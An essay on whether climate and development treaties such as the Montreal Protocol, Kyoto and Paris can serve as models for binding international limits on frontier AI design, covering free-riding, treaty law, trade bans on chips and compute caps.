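# Climate and development governance as a model for binding international limits on AI design

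## What is being compared: climate treaties, development finance and limits on AI design

Climate and development governance is the body of treaties, international organisations and payments through which states limit damage to the shared environment and support poorer countries. It includes the agreements that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, the Kyoto and Paris agreements on greenhouse gases, and the funds through which richer states pay part of poorer states' costs. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy want to adapt these tools to set binding international limits on how companies and governments build AI systems. The limits would mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

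A treaty limiting AI design is a separate subject from AI's environmental footprint. Data centres use electricity and water, and their emissions are a matter for ordinary climate policy, like those of a steelworks. A treaty on AI design would deal with other dangers, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid or its operators losing control of it. Those dangers would remain even if every data centre ran on solar power. The two subjects overlap mainly where a rule limits the computing that goes into a model, since less computing also uses less electricity.

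### Why states hold back from restraint

A country that closes a coal-fired power station pays for the replacement, but every country benefits from the slightly reduced warming, including those that closed nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the cutting to others, and if they all do so, the warming continues, even though nearly all would prefer a joint effort. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem, and they call it free-riding when a state benefits from other states' restraint without sharing the cost. Katzenstein (2025) remarks in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* that students of world politics have conventionally seen the environment in these terms.

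Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the same description to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if many of them would prefer to invest more. Careful development costs money for testing and research. It also takes time, which matters if the first company to market keeps an advantage. It can mean a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or no product at all, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties. Much of the benefit goes to outsiders, and a company that does not pay for harm to bystanders will tend to spend too little on preventing it. They give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers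 as well as the people in the cars.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar problem for states. A country gains when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities, but would rather keep its own advantage. This problem looks harder for AI than for climate, because a state that free-rides on AI limits may gain not just savings, as with climate policy, but also a lead, perhaps a military one, over the states that held back.

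The danger itself, however, may encourage restraint. Most countries' emissions hardly alter their own climate, whereas one careless AI developer might bring disaster on itself along with everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a single developer's carelessness could devastate the AI industry, but that developers would still take too little care because their competitors would bear most of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model of two rival firms that share a risk of disaster, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only mutual restraint is stable when it is high enough, and either can be stable in between. Self-interest might therefore produce some restraint without a treaty, but how much depends on the size of a danger that nobody has measured and that rivals may estimate very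 differently.

Some company leaders now publicly favour a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the leading firms.

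Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for anyone who cooperates when others don't, a small gain for anyone who cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. The list helps explain environmental treaties, whose tools each act on one of these conditions. Inspection can raise trust, payments reduce what a state stands to lose by joining, and trade restrictions reduce what it gains by staying out. Askell and colleagues also concede that late entrants to a market sometimes do better than pioneers, which would make the cooperation problem milder if it held for AI.

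### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, usually in stages. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states adopted in 1969 and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, the year it took effect, sets out the rules. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally requires a two-thirds vote. Then states sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's duties, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

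Ratification is a state's formal act of consent to a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval before it gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A treaty among many states commonly enters into force only once a fixed number have consented, and some treaties also require certain kinds of states to be among them. An AI treaty could require ratification by the states that host frontier developers, so that none of them would have to comply before its main rivals did.

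Once in force, the treaty is binding, meaning it creates a legal duty for the states that are party to it, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a state that never joins can free-ride without violating it. A treaty of this type also would not bind companies directly. A limit on AI models would bind the United States or China, and each would then need its own rules to bind its developers.

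The general remedies for breach of a treaty are weak. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. That is a real threat in a trade pact, but in a treaty of restraint it means responding to pollution with more pollution, or to a secret training run by lifting the limit for everyone.

States can also leave. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change lets a party give one year's notice of withdrawal once the treaty has bound it for three years. The United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify the convention and is the only country to have announced that it will leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations (2026) lists its exit for 27 February 2027. It had already left the Paris Agreement in January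 2026 under a clause with the same terms, which the United Nations' notice *Paris Agreement* (2025) reproduces. A state that had to respect AI limits for one more year after giving notice would give up a good deal, even though a year is short compared with a century of warming.

Environmental negotiators have often started with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions, and left specific duties to later treaties called protocols. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set the framework, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added the duties. According to the United Nations guide, this method makes treaty-making simpler and faster. It can still be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). For AI, the method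 could let governments agree on aims before they know which limits make sense. But because treaties bind only the states that consent to them, a state could join the framework, take part in every meeting and decline every protocol.

Some states may also consent to a treaty only if they are paid, and the payment can come from development finance, the grants, cheap loans and technology that richer states supply to poorer ones. A poor country has little reason to pay for restraint when others caused most of the problem, so a treaty can offer it a conditional transfer, which is money or technology it receives if it adopts a standard or delivers a result. One way to set the amount is to match the incremental cost, the extra cost a state bears because it complies.

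### Four kinds of design constraint

A design constraint is a rule about how developers may build an AI system or what properties the system must have. Rules about use are a separate matter. A law that forbids the police to run facial recognition in public squares leaves the software as it was. Design constraints come in four kinds:

- Limits on inputs cap what goes into a system. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).
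- Limits on capabilities rule out systems that can do certain things, such as break into other people's computers, whatever resources went into them.
- Required properties are features that every system must have. A common example is a working shutdown: the system stops when its operators tell it to, and does not resist.
- Process rules prescribe steps for the developer, such as testing before release, and leave the product itself open. Askell and colleagues would add a willingness to delay a release, or to abandon a project that fails to meet a high bar of safety.

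Limits on AI design differ in how directly they restrict what is dangerous. A compute cap is a simple number, but a better training method could produce a dangerous model using less compute than the cap allows. A capability limit restricts the dangerous capability itself, but it requires testing, and the developer may discover the capability only after training.

A voluntary limit from October 2026 gives an idea of what a developer might give up. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that outsiders can download its files and run or modify it on their own machines. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, while keeping general coding skills. The company did not want the release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot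 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. Moonshot put V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, at 85.7%, so the cuts moved Kimi from almost five points ahead of this competitor to almost five points behind. Some of the lost skill also had peaceful uses, because people who repair software need to find its flaws too.

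Moonshot's restraint was partial, since even after the cuts the new model is a far more capable attacker than the previous one, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%. In the terms above, Moonshot limited an input, its training data, to limit a capability. No treaty required Moonshot to do this or requires DeepSeek to do the same. China had proposed export controls on AI-driven malware technology a week earlier, but the draft was still open for public comment.

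### The nuclear analogy and the environmental one

Writers looking for a precedent for AI limits turn more often to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and concluded that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Both technologies have civilian and military uses and could harm whole societies, and the rivalry over AI recalls the Cold War. The proposals include a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and controls on advanced chips like those on bomb-grade uranium and plutonium.

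Hatz also lists objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private firms lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and progress is fast. The bombing of Hiroshima also gave governments a shared view of the nuclear danger, and they have no such view of AI.

Several of these objections support the comparison with environmental governance. Greenhouse gases also come from ordinary business in every sector, much of it private, and no government can simply forbid the activity. Climate policy didn't follow a single catastrophe like Hiroshima either. Katzenstein, drawing on the political scientist Bentley Allan, describes how scientists put warming on the agenda despite large uncertainties by presenting it as a security problem with possibly catastrophic consequences. Cihon and colleagues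 draw lessons for AI from environmental and trade agreements, including a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which strict rules deter states from joining and wide membership tends to weaken the rules.

Climate policy has no obvious advantage over arms control in detecting software or in speed, though, and it has much less experience with military rivalry. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on the grounds that a precedent can be useful even where it does not fit, since people can also learn from failure, and that holds for climate too. The two traditions also overlap. "Chips for Peace", a proposal named after and modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would share the benefits of AI broadly and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that do not join. Environmental treaties have used both methods.

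These regimes differ widely, but they can be compared by asking what each rule limited, whom it bound, how others checked compliance, who paid, and what happened. In the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one company voluntarily limited the hacking material in its training data, checked compliance with its own test, and bore the cost. The resulting model was somewhat worse at attacking software. For treaties, the last question is usually the hardest to answer, because a state can meet a lenient target without changing its behavior, and damage can fall for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

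## The Montreal Protocol: phase-outs backed by trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty in which states agreed to stop making and using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer. The main cause of the damage was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone.

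The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs restricts what manufacturers may put into a refrigerator, so it is closer to a design constraint than most environmental rules are. The Protocol worked, and its trade restrictions have obvious appeal for AI policy, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to its success.

### From a framework to dated cuts

The 1985 Vienna Convention committed its parties to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information about the ozone layer, but it set no limit on any chemical. Two months after governments adopted it, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

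The protocol applies to a list of substances, which originally named five CFCs and three halons, gases used to fight fires. Each state must limit both its production and its consumption of the listed substances. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Neither figure measures what leaks into the air, because governments would have had no practical way to count leaks from millions of refrigerators, whereas factories and customs offices already kept records.

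The protocol sets a timetable for each group of substances. The 1987 text froze CFCs at their 1986 level, then required a cut of 20% by 1993 and of 50% by 1998. Those steps would not have saved the ozone layer, and within five years the parties had agreed instead to phase out CFCs completely in developed countries by 1996. They have also extended the list of controlled substances to nearly 100.

The treaty gives developing countries a grace period if their annual consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it took effect for them. They could start the original cuts ten years late, and their deadline for ending CFC use became 2010. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by richer parties has also covered their incremental costs.

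The parties can exempt a use as essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. A panel of technical experts reviews each request before the parties decide. Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug, stayed exempt for years after CFCs were phased out of new refrigerators. The phase-outs also don't cover feedstocks, which are substances that a factory uses up in making other chemicals.

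The Montreal Protocol's most unusual feature is its adjustment procedure, which lets the parties tighten the timetable for substances already on the list. States agree to this procedure when they ratify the protocol. The parties first try for consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new timetable binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. Adding a substance to the list still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

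### What happened to the chemicals and to the ozone

Meg Seki, the Montreal Protocol's executive secretary, told the parties in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The protocol has 198 parties: every state in the world and the European Union. There have been breaches, including a serious case of illegal CFC-11 production, but no government has left.

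The atmosphere responds much more slowly, because CFCs last for decades. If current policies continue, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from a 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of 2026.

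The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually large ring of polar winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

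The feedstock exemption has proved to be a weakness. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of the exempt material would escape and, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), that its production would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, they expect this to delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11), until about 2073. The recovery date they project without this delay is evidently later than the WMO's 2040, so the length of the delay is a safer figure to quote than the year.

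### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the replacements for CFCs were also harmful. Industry turned first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage ozone, though less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. In October of that year the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs, even though they do not deplete ozone. The legal basis was the Vienna Convention, whose duties extend to changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

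The amendment requires countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, so some use will continue. Developed countries began cutting consumption in 2019 and must reach 85% below their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries froze consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, starts in 2028 and must cut by 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that the schedule will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

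Almost all parties have met their initial targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). But the parties are still eliminating HCFCs while they cut HFCs, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes the growing workload this means for the treaty's institutions.

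### The trade measures, and why they might work

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. A year after the treaty took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A further ban covered imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Negotiators also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties later dropped that idea as impractical. A non-member could be exempted from the restrictions if the parties found, from its data, that it was complying with the protocol's rules.

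These bans were meant to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling their output back to members. They also made joining more attractive as membership grew, because the market open to outsiders shrank until staying out made little commercial sense. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point and calls the protocol "self-enforcing", the diplomats' term for a treaty that states join and obey because doing so is in their interest.

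*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2009), credits the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. Barrett argues that a government can decline to join a treaty it finds too expensive, so penalties for members who break the rules achieve little unless something also discourages staying out.

A small example in the style of his models shows the difficulty. Suppose ten states share a problem. A state that exercises restraint loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will do this alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten do it, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

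Without trade measures, only four countries join. Members will carry out the treaty only if they gain from it collectively, and three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would abandon it. Four members each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of them leaves, because the other three would then stop and the leaver would get nothing. The six outsiders get 4 each at no cost. A fifth member would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so no outsider joins, and most of the possible benefit is lost.

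Now suppose that members and outsiders stop trading, and that each state loses 0.5 for every state on the other side of the treaty line. Let *k* be the number of other states that have joined. A state that joins them gets:

(*k* + 1) − 3.5 − 0.5 × (9 − *k*)

A state that stays out gets:

*k* − 0.5 × *k*

The difference between the two is *k* − 7. Joining therefore pays once more than seven others have joined.

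| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

When all ten states are in the treaty, each gets the full 6.5. A state that left would get only 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so none gains by leaving. Since no state is outside the treaty, none suffers the trade losses.

When few states have joined, trade restrictions hurt the members, who are then the ones cut off from most of the world. In the table, five members would each get 5 − 3.5 − 2.5 = −1, which is worse than having no treaty. It is stable for every state to join, and also for none to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a global public good such as a stable climate creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each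 state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Negotiators can reduce the risk by delaying the treaty's start until enough states have ratified. Suppose the duties and the trade ban apply only once eight states have ratified. The first seven then lose nothing by ratifying early, the eighth brings the treaty into force and gets 3.5 instead of nothing, and the last two do better by joining than by staying out. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, requiring ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Kigali's trade ban separately needed 70 ratifications and does not begin until 2033.

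The example leaves out differences between real states. A large economy with many suppliers loses less from a ban than a small one does. Members must also be willing to bear their own share of the lost trade. If the cost of restraint in the example were above 5.5, the trade measure would fail, because a state would gain by leaving even a treaty that all the others had joined.

### Other reasons the ozone treaty succeeded

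The ozone problem was easier than most, and sceptics can explain much of the success without trade measures, usually starting with substitutes. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and had no reason to miss CFCs once another gas could do the same work. In the example, if substitutes cut the cost of restraint from 3.5 to 1.5, joining would be worthwhile for a state once more than five others had joined. At a cost below 1, every state would restrain itself even if no other did.

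In 1987, however, manufacturers still had no ready substitute for CFCs in several uses, such as car air conditioning. The treaty helped to produce substitutes because, as Inside Climate News points out, it guaranteed that CFCs would disappear from the market and so gave chemical companies a reason to invest in replacements. Cheap substitutes therefore explain the rapid tightening of the treaty's limits after 1990 better than they explain the original agreement.

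It also helped that few companies made CFCs, mainly in the United States, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. The largest producer, the American firm DuPont, made many other things. DuPont had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had good commercial reasons. CFCs were cheap and easy for competitors to make, while the replacements would be more expensive and would need the kind of research DuPont was good at. A worldwide ban would also prevent foreign rivals from undercutting it. That protection depended on wide membership, so DuPont's interest and the trade measures reinforced each other.

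Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on the interests of the United States. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If no other country had acted, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates ran far into the future and depended on the value placed on a life, but even the lower one was more than 60 times the estimated cost. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

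If those numbers were even roughly right, the United States had no free-rider problem to overcome, because it stood to gain more by cutting CFCs alone than the cuts would cost. That would explain why the largest consumer of CFCs led the negotiations. It would also make Montreal poor evidence that a treaty can make reluctant powers cooperate.

Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol than the United States and Europe did. Those with darker-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer, and they could have benefited from a recovering ozone layer at American and European expense. India resisted at first because it was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then the import ban was in force, but the richer parties had also just agreed to pay, so we can't tell from the timing whether the trade threat or the money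 persuaded them.

Nearly nine in ten parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, years before its trade ban begins. The ban may have been unnecessary, or governments may have acted because they saw it coming, and manufacturers certainly plan that far ahead. Barrett and fellow economists, writing in Project Syndicate after the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, take the second view. They argue that the trade measure makes ratification "in every country's interest", even that of the United States, where the amendment won strong bipartisan support in the Senate. Kigali's record does not settle the matter either, because the amendment also had funding for poorer countries and existing substitutes for many uses, and a threat that works leaves little evidence because no one has to carry it out.

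The Montreal Protocol probably began because of American self-interest and spread to countries with weaker reasons to act because of trade restrictions and payments. Low costs made all of this easier. An AI treaty would need a replacement for each of these factors, and American self-interest and low costs would be the hardest to replace.

### What an AI version would look like

Advanced chips are the obvious good to restrict, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and they are far harder to make than CFCs were. Under a Montreal-style treaty, members would adopt a design constraint, such as a cap on training compute or a required shutdown, and would sell advanced chips and the machines for making them only to other members. The "Chips for Peace" proposal works roughly this way.

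Members could also restrict their markets by allowing only companies based in member states to sell AI services there. This would put pressure to join on states that have chips but need customers. Refrigerator makers faced a similar restriction in the early 1990s, when they needed their governments to join the Montreal Protocol to keep their export customers.

Either measure would differ from an ordinary export control. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but it did not offer to lift the restrictions if China adopted rules on AI design. A government that has no way to earn access has no reason to change its behaviour, except to learn to do without the restricted goods. Writing about carbon tariffs in Project Syndicate, Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that unilateral trade measures may only invite retaliation, whereas a treaty applies the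 same rule to its own members and is open to any country that accepts it.

Other parts of the Montreal design would transfer more easily than the trade ban. An AI treaty could let its parties adjust a compute cap by vote, without ratifying the treaty again, which would help if better training methods kept making the old cap obsolete. The rule that exempts non-parties from the trade ban if they comply anyway would help with Taiwan, a major producer of advanced chips that cannot join most UN treaties. Essential-use exemptions could allow some defensive security research with models that would otherwise be illegal.

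The Protocol's experience with feedstocks, however, suggests caution about exemptions. A treaty might exempt models that a company uses only internally, on the grounds that they never reach the public. If companies then did more and more of their work with such models, exempt use could exceed regulated use, as it did with feedstocks. The Protocol's ten-year grace period for poor countries also looks dangerous for AI. It was tolerable for refrigerators because those countries used few of them and the damage built up slowly, but it would encourage AI developers to move to any exempt country with enough electricity.

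The market restrictions are also hard to apply to products that were made with a banned technology but don't contain it. Customs officers could find CFCs in a refrigerator but could not tell whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with them, and the parties gave up trying. Much of what AI produces would raise the same problem. Members could block a foreign chatbot, but they would struggle to identify a drug, a machine part or a piece of software that a banned model had helped to design.

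### The objections

The most serious objection is that a banned AI capability has no substitute. CFCs did harm through a side effect, which chemists could remove while keeping the cooling. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the useful one. The ability to find flaws in software is an example, and a military that wants to exploit those flaws will not accept a harmless replacement. States would then lose a lot through restraint, and for rivals who feared falling behind, the loss would include the lead that others might gain. If each state lost 6 through restraint in the ten-state example instead of 3.5, a member of the complete treaty would get 4 by staying and 4.5 by leaving, so even a universal trade ban would not keep it in.

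This objection is weaker for some design constraints than for others. A customer who wants a program to write letters or check invoices loses nothing if the program also shuts down when told to. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost some hacking skill but kept its general coding skills, which suggests that partial substitutes may exist even for a limit on capability. But a compute cap low enough to prevent dangerous models would probably also prevent some very useful ones, and no one has a substitute for those comparable to the refrigerants that replaced CFCs.

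Withholding chips also cannot shut out a state that makes its own. Suppose one of the ten states is nearly self-sufficient and loses only 0.2 for each state across the treaty line. With the other nine inside, it gets 9 − 1.8 = 7.2 by staying out and 6.5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty survives in this example because the other nine still do better inside than out. But a single holdout could be more dangerous for AI than for CFCs, where it adds only a little to a worldwide total. A country that goes on building frontier models might cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent, or gain a military advantage over everyone who complied.

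Withholding chips may also make the problem worse over time. Each year of restriction gives the excluded state more reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, withholding chips no longer puts pressure on it. The treaty's members would have to win that state's consent before then, or find something else it needs.

India could make its own CFCs, but it depended on other countries for an export market, and it wanted money and access to the new technology. Similarly, a large state that makes its own chips might still join to sell to foreign customers, or in exchange for the same restraint by its rivals. The trade ban would then mainly affect smaller states that depend on imported chips, and could stop them from becoming havens for developers who wanted to avoid the rules. It would do much less to bring in a leading power, which would need its own reasons to want the limit, as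 the United States had with CFCs.

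## Kyoto and Paris: binding targets, then national pledges

The climate treaties lacked most of what made the Montreal Protocol work. Coal, oil and gas had no cheap substitutes when governments began negotiating in the 1990s, and few governments expected to gain by cutting emissions on their own. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement restricts trade with states outside it.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialised country a binding limit on its emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and reports on it, and others comment. Kyoto is closer to what a binding limit on AI design would require, though writers who want a climate-style treaty for AI usually have Paris in mind.

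### Kyoto's national budgets

The Kyoto Protocol, made under the 1992 framework convention on climate change, set emissions limits for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. Each limit was a percentage change from emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Community agreed to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Canada and Japan by 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. China, India and the other developing countries had no limits.

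The percentage determined a budget in tonnes for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6% cut could emit 5 × 94 = 470 million tonnes over the period. If it was heading for 500 million, it could cut further at home or buy allowances for the extra 30 million from a country with a surplus. It could also earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries. Trading suits greenhouse gases because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so countries can make the cuts where they cost least.

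A country that finished over budget lost 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for every tonne of excess. In the example, the 30 million tonnes of excess would lead to a deduction of 39 million, which is like paying about 5.4% annual interest over five years. The country also lost the right to sell allowances and had to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

States could avoid the penalty because they still had to negotiate the next round of budgets. A country facing a deduction of 39 million tonnes could hold out for a budget 39 million tonnes larger, or refuse a new target altogether. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful, since Kyoto required an amendment for any penalty with binding consequences and the parties never adopted one.

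### Who stayed out, and who left

The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. In *After Paris*, which compares AI summits with climate conferences, Perlo (2025) blames negotiators for being too optimistic about what was politically possible in the United States. US politicians saw that the treaty would restrict their own economy while China's could keep growing with coal.

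Kyoto could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36%, so once it withdrew its support, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. An AI treaty that required ratification by every state with frontier developers would give the last one to ratify the same bargaining power.

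Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but let its emissions rise far above its target. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period covered by its target. The government estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, while the treaty set no penalty for leaving.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

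All 36 countries that took part throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period formally complied with their targets. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) examined these countries' final accounts in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*. Only nine had emitted more than their budgets, and all nine covered the excess with credits. As a group, the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but about 2.2 billion tonnes of that was a surplus in the former Soviet bloc, where industry had collapsed after 1990, before the treaty existed.

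To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without it. In *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (2016), Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They matched countries that had targets with similar countries that did not, and compared how emissions changed in each group. Countries with targets emitted about 7% less carbon dioxide than the matched countries.

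Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) were more sceptical in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. For each major emitter with a target, they weighted the emissions of countries without targets so that the combined path matched the emitter's before the treaty, then checked whether the two paths separated afterwards. They found very little evidence that the treaty had reduced emissions. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the governments that accepted targets were often those that already wanted to cut emissions.

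Some of the emissions that members avoided may have moved abroad. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) calculated the carbon released in making the goods that 40 countries traded with one another between 1995 and 2007. When an importing country had a Kyoto target and the exporter did not, the carbon in that trade rose by about 8%. In an earlier study, they found that targets had cut members' domestic emissions by about 7% but had not reduced the emissions caused by what their people consumed. If that is right, much of the 7% cut may have come from production of goods such as steel and cement moving to other countries.

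### A Kyoto for computing power

A cap on training compute has to apply to each model rather than to each state's total. A literal AI version of Kyoto would cap the total, giving each state a compute budget and letting states trade what they did not use. A thousand small models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each use as much compute as one large model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but the large one is much more likely to have dangerous abilities. Trading would add to the risk by letting one developer buy enough permits for an enormous training run.

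The carry-forward penalty also fits AI badly. Deducting 1.3 times a state's excess emissions from its next budget makes some sense for carbon, because lower emissions later can partly compensate for higher ones now. But a smaller compute budget in 2030 would do nothing about a dangerous model that a state's companies trained in 2028.

Kyoto's accounting is more useful to AI policy than its penalties. The protocol's members measured emissions in the same unit by common methods, so at the end of a commitment period they could tell which country had exceeded its emissions limit and by how much. The Paris Agreement kept only part of this common accounting.

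### Paris: a duty to promise

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. It works in a repeating cycle rather than by dividing the necessary cuts among countries.

Every five years, each party submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its plan for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The party decides what to count, which year to measure from and how much to cut. Many poorer states submit one target they will meet on their own and a stronger one that depends on outside money.

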